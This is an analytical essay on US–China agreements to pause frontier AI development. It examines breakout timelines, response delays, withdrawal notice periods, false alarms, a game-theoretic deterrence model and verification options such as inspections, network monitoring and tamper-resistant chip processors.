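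An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz on 14 August 2002, though intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier. The United States accused Iran of seeking nuclear weapons that December, and IAEA inspectors visited the plant in February 2003. The agency's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until September 2005. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, eight months after Iran produced its first low-enriched uranium at Natanz. Britain, France and Germany had spent much of the time since the plant was revealed negotiating with Iran, which twice agreed to suspend enrichment. Many governments also distrusted American claims about secret weapons after the mistaken ones about Iraq.

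| Case | First evidence | Public accusation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 | No firm countermeasure before the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in September 1989 |
| 9M729 missile | By 2013 | 2014 | US withdrawal from the treaty in August 2019 |
| Natanz enrichment plant | August 2002 | December 2002 | UN sanctions in December 2006 |

The accusations came fairly soon after the first evidence, but the responses took at least four more years, partly because the governments could wait without much risk. In 1985 the head of the American arms control agency said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed US security, and the Krasnoyarsk radar never operated. The strongest response, ending the treaty, also had a large drawback because it would release the violator from any limits it still observed. A government that restarted its AI programme after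 a breach would have the same problem.

Governments can act much faster when they think they must. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and the US Navy began its blockade ten days later. The photographs were strong evidence, President Kennedy believed the missiles would soon be ready to fire, and the navy already had the ships it needed. An unexplained power bill or a few thousand missing chips would be much weaker evidence, so ten days would be a fast response to an AI breach.

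### What could a government do about an AI breakout?

Most responses are slower to take effect than to order. The times in this table start after the decision and are rough judgements.

| Response | Time to take effect | What must stand ready |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting AI development | About three months for a new model, weeks to refine an old one | Chips, researchers, data and tested code |
| Cutting off rented chips abroad | Hours to days | Legal authority and knowledge of who the customers are |
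| Stopping chip exports | Days to stop deliveries, a year or more to slow research much | Matching rules in allied countries |
| Trade sanctions | Weeks to hurt, possibly years to change a policy | Other sources for the rival's goods |
| Sabotage | Days with existing access, years without it | Access to the right networks or equipment |
| Military attack | Hours to days | A known target, and acceptance of the risk of war |

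#### Restarting development

Restarting is the most obvious response because a government doesn't have to find the violator's data centre or persuade an ally. But even if it decided as quickly as Kennedy did, it would need more than three months to train a new frontier model, and then more time to test and deploy it. The delay would be longer if its best researchers had moved to other work or its chips were serving customers. Gan's worked example sets the restart delay to zero, so it overstates how long any real government would have to respond.

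A government could shorten the delay by keeping a research team together, holding a data centre in reserve and running small rehearsals. But the same preparations would help it break out of the agreement, and its rival might not believe they were only insurance. An agreement could let both sides keep a restart team under inspection, but every month they cut from the restart time would also shorten an open breakout.

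The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's model, a government restarts if the power it would regain is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. With his illustrative values, restarting is worth 1.0 to the compliant country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. These values assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 20 percent if only the violator advances. Waiting would be better if the risk in a race were above about 53 percent and nothing else changed. A government that signed the agreement because it feared superintelligence might therefore hesitate to build it in response, and a violator might count on that.

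#### Cutting off chips and trade

The United States can stop chip exports within days. It announced broad restrictions on China on 7 October 2022 and had them in force two weeks later. Its allies' matching rules on chipmaking equipment did not take effect until July 2023 in Japan and September in the Netherlands. To avoid such a gap after a breakout, the United States would need its allies to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger their controls.

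Stopping exports doesn't remove the chips a violator already has. Suppose its stock would have doubled every year but stops growing when the exports end. After six months, it would have 29 percent fewer chips than it would have had with exports. If research speed follows the square root of compute, its research would be only about 16 percent slower. After two years, it would have a quarter of the expected chips and work at half the expected speed. The effect on China would be smaller because it also makes its own AI chips. Cutting off chips that a violator rents in other countries would work much faster, though a secret programme would probably avoid using rented chips.

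China could use trade against the United States as well. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Ford ran short of magnets and closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. Such restrictions can cause damage within two months, but they work only if the other government gives way, which can take years. Iran signed its nuclear deal more than eight years after the first UN sanctions. A state that believed it was months from a decisive lead would have a strong reason to put up with the losses.

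#### Sabotage and force

Some strategists want mutual threats of sabotage to restrain AI development even without an agreement. A government could use sabotage to respond quickly to a breach only if it had prepared long before. Symantec, a security company, traced early work on the Stuxnet computer worm to 2005. The worm probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 or 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and Iran replaced them. Attackers might need less time to disrupt an ordinary data centre, but they could lose access whenever the operator changed its software. They also couldn't announce a specific threat without helping the operator find the weakness.

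An air strike would be the fastest way to stop a project at a known site. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor on 6 September 2007, and American officials did not publish their accusation until April 2008. Syria had no nuclear weapons, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and it would not destroy copies of the models kept elsewhere. Neither government should assume that the other would take that risk while the evidence was still disputed.

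### Notice of withdrawal

The rules for leaving an agreement can provide some of the extra time governments need to respond. Many treaties require a state to announce its withdrawal months before its obligations end, which warns the other parties and lets them prepare while the limits still apply. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that a long wait discourages sudden, opportunistic exits.

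The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937. The notice period had given it time to design the ships and plan the work.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) proposes a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke therefore bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, rather than on the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt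 data centre, which allows twelve.

Four months' notice would be fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*, so most require longer. Among arms treaties, START required six months and its successor, New START, only three.

The comparison with construction suits an outsider that has to build its first large site, but it fits a US–China breakout less well because both countries already have the buildings and chips. If either left the agreement, the other would mainly need to know how long its own restart would take. Four months' notice would cover three months of training and about one month for everything else, but only if the departing state kept to the limits and allowed inspections until the notice expired. If it could start training on the day it gave notice, the notice would protect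 the other state no more than any other announcement of a breakout.

Notice periods also bind only states that are willing to follow them, and a state that cheats in secret gives no notice. In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke notes that many states don't recognise the withdrawal. Russia avoided New START's notice period by announcing in 2023 that it was suspending its participation.

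A long notice period could force the victim of a secret breach to keep observing the limits while its rival advanced. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend or end a bilateral treaty after a material breach by the other party, but it must first notify the other party and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. An AI agreement would therefore work better if it required long notice from a state that has merely changed its mind and allowed a much faster release for a state that can show a breach.

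### False alarms

A fast release is dangerous if the evidence is wrong. Gan's model leaves out this danger by assuming that every finding is true. Real monitors would make mistakes, and governments would sometimes draw stronger conclusions than the evidence supported.

In his 1984 report, Reagan called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation. He expressed more confidence that the Soviet Union had been involved in the use of toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, although that charge was weaker. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later concluded that "yellow rain", the supposed toxin in Southeast Asia, was bee droppings.

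Clearing an innocent state can also take a long time. In August 1998 news broke that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors got in nine months later, after negotiations, and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. If the United States had been bound to act within four months, it would have acted on a mistaken suspicion.

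A simple example shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any month that a state is breaking out. Monitors raise an alarm in 90 percent of the months with a breakout and in 2 percent of the months without one. Out of 1,000 months, 10 have a breakout and produce 9 alarms, and the other 990 produce about 20 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the alarms are real. If both countries promised to restart at the first alarm, and neither ever cheated, there would be a 91 percent chance that a false alarm ended their agreement within five years.

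Gan's illustrative values suggest how sure of a breach a government should be before it restarts, though no evidence supports the particular numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. A government that restarts by mistake therefore loses 1.5, assuming its rival then restarts too, while one that waits after a real breach loses 0.4. On these values, a government should restart only if it thinks a breach is at least 79 percent likely.

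The damage from a mistaken restart could be greater than the values imply. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the chips that piled up during an agreement would make a race after its collapse much faster and more dangerous. This matters little to somebody who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, but a great deal to somebody who puts that risk at 10 percent and doubts that an ordinary race would have included a software intelligence explosion.

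In the example, a single alarm has only a 31 percent chance of being real. Suppose a second, independent check confirms 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 10 percent of false alarms. A confirmed alarm would then be about 80 percent likely to be real, just enough to justify a restart. The chance of losing the agreement to an error within five years would fall from 91 percent to 21 percent.

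But checking whether an alarm is real takes time. If the breakout time is six months and the response delay is four, the government has to confirm the breach within two months. If the first alarm comes after one month and the check takes two, the confirmation comes a month too late. Skipping the check would let the government respond in time, but more than two-thirds of restarts would then follow false alarms.

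A government could save some time by preparing to respond while it checked whether an alarm was real. It could recall researchers and free up chips for training, then reverse both steps if the alarm proved false. It might even start training under the rival's inspection and promise to delete the model if there turned out to be no breach. That would avoid most of the delay, but a state that wanted to break out of the agreement could invent an alarm as an excuse to start training.

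## How do the delays add up during a pause?

A pause can become less safe every month even if both sides obey it, because their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built this effect into a model of breakout, detection and response in November 2026. In his main example, two rival countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the pause is worth to them. His inputs are illustrative, and modest changes to them move this limit by many months.

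The example resembles the pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, and several inputs come from the project's August 2026 proposal for domestic regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*. That proposal estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It also assumed, for illustration, that takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half, from an automated coder to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Gan's version, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop at the automated-coder stage, and they plan to stay there for 36 months.

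### Catching up with a paused leader

A country six months behind a rival that has stopped needs more than six months to catch up if much of its progress comes from that rival. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less left to learn from them as they caught up.

Gan calls this borrowed progress *diffusion*. Let G be the capability gap, a the amount of it that the follower's own research closes each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the rate

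a + δG.

Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes less and less. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

This reaches zero when e^(δt) equals 1 + δG₀/a. Writing u for δG₀/a, which compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops, gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

To relate this to the original lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was then advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

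(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

The catch-up time is twice the lag when u is about 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start of the pause. A follower six months behind then takes 12 months to catch up, with diffusion closing about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed compared with the start |
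|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as it gains chips and better AI. Gan therefore uses a slightly lower diffusion rate, 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan chose the parameters so that a six-month lag would produce a 12-month catch-up time, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a result. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag, with the follower's own research supplying the rest.

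The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by protecting its secrets or by restricting the follower's hardware. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months in the full model, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. An agreement that made all research public would probably shorten the catch-up time, because the follower could learn faster.

### How a pause shortens the catch-up time

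If both countries comply, the capability gap stays the same, but factories keep making chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore has four times as much compute, and does its own research twice as fast, as one that starts when the pause begins.

| Start of the breakout | Compute | Speed of own research | Catch-up time |
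|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.25 months |
| Month 12 | 4 | 2 | 8.61 months |
| Month 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.10 months |
| Month 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 months |

Catch-up time falls more slowly than research speed rises, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion in the model. The simple formula gives nearly the same result. After two years, a is four times as large, so u drops from 3.9 to about 1 and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.1.

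Inspections that are fast enough when the two governments sign can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, a breakout at the start of the pause leaves the leader two months to respond before the follower overtakes it. If the breakout starts a year later, inspectors find the programme more than a month after the follower has overtaken. Anyone comparing the two countries' permitted models over that year would have seen no change.

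How quickly this happens depends on chip production. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's limit would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. But even Gan's six-month doubling is probably too fast for Plan A, the agreement he wants to test. According to Plan A figures quoted by Forethought, compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. Plan A would not freeze capability until 2035, during the slower period. In the middle of the 26 to 100 percent range, compute takes five years to grow tenfold, compared with 20 months at Gan's rate. If nothing else in his example changed, the limit would come after nearly five years, about when Plan A's pause is due to end.

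Forethought is much more worried about the same growth. It uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under Plan A, compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The two analyses disagree less about chips than they seem to. Gan's rule makes research about three times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute, but his table covers only a 16-fold increase. For the 10,000-fold increase that Forethought considers, his rule would make research 100 times as fast and shorten a year-long takeoff to less than four days. A takeoff that fast is possible only if training runs shorten as much as everything else.

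Algorithms could also accumulate during a pause, along with chips. Plan A would let companies research and publish new algorithms while governments forbade the use of dangerous ones. Forethought warns that a violator could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. Gan's follower has no such store of methods and starts learning from the leader again only when it breaks out. A real follower could spend the pause collecting the leader's methods and catch up faster than his table suggests.

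*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* points out that an ineffective pause could also leave the world worse off by using up political will and the leader's head start. It still says that even a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

To find out when the shrinking catch-up time would end an agreement, Gan considers what each government would gain from cheating. In his example, a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for a race.

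These values come from a short calculation. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a successful violator gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one races and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful violation is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, where the first 0.8 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

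A government thinking of cheating compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble. It gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. If q is the chance of being caught in time, the gamble is worth exactly as much as compliance when

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q = 2.5,

which gives a q of about 0.32. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter because a violator loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains only 0.7 if it isn't.

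The model then converts this probability into a speed. During a breakout, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of at least one finding within it is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, mw has to be at least 0.383, a number Gan calls ξ. The necessary rate of detection is therefore

m = ξ/w.

With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. An inspectorate this slow can still deter a violator, even though the average finding would come 19 months after the follower had caught up. Nearly a third of findings would come early enough, and the violator can't know whether its own case will be one of them.

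But if a government cheats anyway, it has a 68 percent chance of success. The rival is safe only if it has correctly judged how much the other government values control, and intelligence agencies can't measure that the way they can count chips. If control were worth 6 instead of 4 to both governments, deterrence would require a 44 percent chance of timely detection, and the limit would move from month 18.9 to about month 12.

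### What the two governments would pay

Monitoring has a price, and both governments have to agree to pay it. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times the monthly rate of detection. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5. That buys at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month, an average of one every 18 months. At that rate, the shortest response window in which monitoring can still deter a breakout is

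0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for deterrence.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Average wait for a finding | Value of restraint after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.0319 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 22 months | 1.30 |
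| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 15 months | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout if somebody paid them. But restraint would then be worth only 0.70, less than the 1.0 that each country expects from a race.

Most governments would want much better than a one-in-three chance of catching a violator. To catch 90 percent of breakouts in time, mw has to equal ln 10, or about 2.3. The average detection time would then have to be about 5.2 months at the start of the pause and 2.5 months after two years. At Gan's price, that much monitoring would initially cost each country more than three times what it gains from restraint, and after two years more than seven times. If both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would catch only 49 percent of breakouts in time at the start and 27 percent after two years. For them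 to afford 90 percent, the price would have to be about 70 percent lower at the start and 86 percent lower after two years.

Gan's price for monitoring is invented. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. If so, money would hardly be an obstacle for two superpowers. The secrets that inspectors would learn may be a bigger obstacle. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can itself endanger a state's security. Gan cites their argument, but his price includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not this danger.

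Verification can also make cheating less attractive by limiting what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead, although the possibility of sudden defection may make the agreement look fragile. In Gan's game, verification would reduce the value of a breakout below 3.2 or lengthen the response window.

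### What a slow response costs

The dates so far leave out the response delay. If we include it, the agreement fails once the catch-up time drops below the critical window plus the delay.

| Price of monitoring | No response delay | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never works | Never works | Never works |

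In the main example, each month of delay shortens the time the agreement can work by about four months. Interpolation between Gan's results gives a limit of about month 7 for a three-month delay, the length of a typical training run, and about month 4 for a four-month delay. If the leader needed more than about 5.1 months to decide, retrain and deploy, the agreement wouldn't work even on its first day.

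Halving the price of monitoring helps the agreement more than removing two months of delay. With monitoring at half price and no delay, deterrence lasts until month 31.8. A follower that broke out after that would not have time to catch up before the planned restart in month 36, so the game no longer applies.

Safety research can also prolong the agreement. In one variant, both countries commit to the same amount of research, and inspectors verify it along with the pause. This makes restraint safer without making a breakout more valuable. Gan estimates that the research would cut the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10 percent risk in the game is cut by that much, deterrence lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Gan calls this result an illustration because it applies a simulated reduction to a risk that he chose.

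### Rivals that are nearly equal

Gan's follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with 1.7 percent of its compute. China is probably stronger than this follower. Forethought puts the shares of world compute before Plan A at 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If China used its chips as well as the United States did, a tenth of the American compute would let it do its own research at about 32 percent of the American speed under the square-root rule.

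The table keeps the follower six months behind in every row but makes it rely less on diffusion and more on its own work.

| Initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a year | Agreement works until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | Month 8.0 |
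| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between the second and third rows. It would catch up in about eight and a half months, and the agreement would work until roughly month 6.

The fourth row describes a follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion. Because compute doubles every six months, the follower has the compute the leader had six months earlier, so it takes six months to make the same progress. A follower with the leader's present compute takes 4.4 months. Deterring that follower requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would buy. Halving the price of monitoring would let such an agreement begin, but under Gan's formula it would end after about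 five months.

A longer lead can offset a rival's compute. At the original price and with no diffusion, a leader would need an 11.6-month lead over a rival with equal compute for the agreement to work at all. If the rival had a quarter of the leader's compute, 4.9 months would be enough.

Plan A would move the two countries towards the bottom of the table. Forethought reports that the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 percent. Public research would also remove much of the American lead in algorithms. The slow growth of compute in the later years would make the agreement last longer than in Gan's main example, but closer parity would make it end sooner. His model does not combine the two effects.

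When neither country has a lead, a single day of secret progress puts the violator ahead. If that were enough to win, no amount of monitoring would deter it. For equal rivals, Gan therefore assumes that a breakout succeeds only when it has opened a decisive lead of Δ months, measured by how far AI would advance in the first Δ months of a full-speed takeoff. For a breakout in month d of the pause, the time needed is

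12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)].

If Δ is 12, a breakout at the start of the pause takes 12 months. A breakout that begins a year into the pause takes 7 months, and one that begins after two years takes 3.9 months. The agreement works until month 12.4 of the pause. If a decisive lead is nine months, the agreement works only until month 5.7, and if it is six months, the agreement never works.

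The same formula can also be applied to a breakout by the leader, which is what China would worry about. In the main example, China has a fixed 12 months to respond, however many chips the United States accumulates. If 12 months' worth of progress would be decisive and growing compute let the United States make that progress faster, the American breakout would become the harder one to deter, and the limit would again be month 12.4. The limit of month 18.9 holds only if a secret American programme would need at least 15.5 months' worth of progress to put China in a position it could not reverse.

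Countries with equal compute can still have unequal bargaining positions. In the main example, each country expects to hold half of the control after a race. If the leader expected 55 percent and the follower 45, restraint would be worth less to the follower, so it would have more reason to cheat. The limit would drop to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expected 60 percent.

### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

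Gan also doubled the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36, and his limit moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. In both versions he used the same compute growth and kept the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12, adjusting its research and diffusion to fit. Takeoff speed could still matter to an agreement, because the test only covers cases where takeoff length doesn't affect the breakout time at the start, which is what most people disagree about.

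The formula for equal rivals gives a very different result if a violator wins only by completing takeoff. The agreement then works until month 22.8 with an 18-month takeoff and, if the planned pause is long enough, until about month 46 with a 36-month takeoff. Takeoff speed therefore matters a great deal if the violator has to get through most of takeoff before its lead is decisive.

The main example also counts being overtaken as losing, even though the leader may still finish first. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the frozen leader after a year, but then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute, completes takeoff in 3.6 months and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If the final milestone decided the contest,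 this follower's breakout would fail even without inspections. The follower would still have spent two years ahead, which could be enough to win if it had found a way to use its advantage. The leader would also have won by rushing through in 3.6 months a takeoff that was supposed to take 18, which a safety agreement is meant to prevent.

### Danger and false findings

The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulation of takeoff behind it gives 80 percent. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter a breach. After 6.1 months, safety research would have lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible. The agreement would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

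The agreement also fails if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk of a single full-speed takeoff from 75 to 25 percent, a race between the two countries carries a 28 percent risk. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from restraint that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3.

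The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on the strong assumption that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI. On that assumption, a 24-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent. If the second country's takeoff instead continues and remains dangerous, the risk is 79 percent. Governments that didn't believe the first country could make its rival's AI safe would see much less reason to agree to a pause.

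The model leaves out false findings of cheating, which would shorten the agreement further. A government that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating, so it is harder to deter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a false finding starts the race anyway. Restraint is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and deterring cheating requires a 39 percent chance of timely detection instead of 32 percent. Both governments would also spend less on monitoring, so the critical window would lengthen from 6.9 months to 9.8. With everything else in the main example unchanged, the agreement would work only until about month 8.

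## What must verification do when warning is short?

Two governments can make an agreement safer by finding breaches sooner or by choosing terms that slow a breakout. The right kind of monitoring depends on the response window, the latest point at which finding a breach still helps.

| Response window | Suitable design | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Many months | Periodic inspections, chip records and intelligence | Yes, but intrusive |
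| Weeks | Continuous monitoring of declared sites | Only small prototypes |
| Days or hours | Rules that the chips themselves enforce | No |
| None | Terms that slow a breakout, or countermeasures prepared in advance | Partly |

The boundaries between the rows are rough judgements.

### Inspections for a window of many months

If the response window is eight months, inspectors could visit each declared site every three months. Forbidden work at a site would run for at most three months before a visit. If the visit uncovered it, the government would have at least five months to study the evidence and settle any arguments about it.

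Records of who owns AI chips would help inspectors know where to go. Under Plan A, factories that make the chips, customers who buy them and data centres that house them would have to register with their government and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Customers would also need permission to resell their chips.

An agreement signed today would have to work roughly like this. IFP argued in August 2026 that governments would otherwise have to use even blunter methods, such as shutting down data centres. It expects intelligence agencies to do much of the certifying of compliance. It also wants American specialists on Chinese technology to work in one organisation and see the same raw intelligence, which might shorten arguments over what a finding means.

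### Continuous monitoring for a window of weeks

Quarterly visits are too infrequent if the warning time is six weeks. Monitors have to watch declared sites continuously and examine the work itself, because they may not be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work by power use alone.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that, like Amodo's pilot, uses devices on the network cables to copy the data passing between chips. The operator commits to records of the work in advance, so it can't quietly change them later. Inspectors then pick some records at random, and a computer with no outside connection reruns that work to check the operator's account. The check could show, for example, whether the chips were answering customers with an approved model or training a new one.

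Random checks can work quickly even if they cover only a small share of jobs. Suppose a violator has to run 200 forbidden jobs a day and inspectors check one job in every thousand. The inspectors have a 63 percent chance of checking at least one forbidden job within five days, and a 95 percent chance within 15 days. The violator could avoid these checks by keeping the jobs out of the records, so the devices have to cover every connection.

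It would be cheaper to check only totals, such as how much computing went into training a model or how a company divided its chips between training and serving customers. The overview's author doubts that totals would be enough.

The checks also have to happen while a model is still in training. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors give no warning if they find a forbidden run after somebody has copied the finished model. He wants agreements to include checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that governments have settled in advance.

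Continuous monitoring does little to reveal a hidden site, which intelligence agencies might still need months or years to find. Monitoring therefore protects an agreement only if hidden sites are too small to produce a decisive lead before they are found.

### Rules enforced by the chips

If a violator needed only days to win, even an instant alarm would come too late, because no government could train a new model in time. Verification would have to rely on chips that block the forbidden work.

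*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes a design in which each AI chip would come with a small second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This guarantee processor could confirm what the chip had done or block work that broke a rule.

If governments use the processors only to *verify* the rules, a chip's owner can still run anything but has to prove what it ran. Other states would then have to respond to a breach themselves, most likely by dropping the limits too. If governments use the processors to *enforce* the rules, the processor might block a chip from training a model beyond a certain size until the model had passed safety tests. A state could not leave such an agreement overnight, because it would first have to break into its chips or make new ones without the processor.

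Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all the major states to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and chips that had not received a new version would lock. Because one state could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the states extend the old version. That doesn't help if the United States and China are the only signatories, since a majority would require both. If either could extend the old rules alone, it might agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips.

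Enforcement can lengthen the breakout time, but it can also lengthen the response delay, because the violator's rival has to unlock its own chips before it can restart. Suppose that with unrestricted chips, a violator needs three months to gain a decisive lead and its rival needs four months to respond. With restricted chips, the violator would first need six months to break into them by hand, and the rival would first need two months to lift the rules on its own.

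| Agreement | Breakout time | Response delay | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | 3 months | 4 months | −1 month |
| Enforced rules, slow tampering | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Enforced rules, violator has a software flaw that frees its chips at once | 3 months | 6 months | −3 months |

These numbers are made up, but they show why enforcement is a gamble on the quality of the chips. If the chips are good, enforcement protects an agreement that verification alone couldn't, but if they have a hidden flaw, it leaves the victim worse off. The violator could then add to the harm by refusing to sign a change that would free the victim's chips.

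Aarne and Petrie therefore think that verification alone would probably be more stable in most cases. The exception is a world where a state could win within hours of breaking the rules, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. But verification alone would leave both countries with large stocks of unrestricted chips, the "dry tinder" that Davidson warned about.

The rules also have to be simple enough for a chip to apply. A chip can count calculations, but it can't easily detect whether they are dangerous, or whether the drone it controls is dropping parcels or bombs, so chips would probably enforce a few simple limits and people would check the rest.

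Inspectors also have to check that nobody has tampered with the chips before they leave the factory. If they tested a random one in every thousand chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of a thousand doctored chips. A violator would need many doctored chips to train a frontier model secretly, but it might need only one to smuggle out a model that somebody else had trained.

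### Terms that slow a breakout

Enforced rules are one way to slow a violator. Governments could also change what each side is allowed to own, study or build, and most of these measures need less new technology than enforced rules do.

#### Capping the growth of compute

In Gan's main example, growing stocks of chips more than halve the follower's catch-up time in two years. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months or slightly more, and inspectors would not have to keep getting faster. A cap on compute is also fairly easy to check. Aarne and Petrie think governments could check it by tracking the chip supply chain, without adding anything to the chips.

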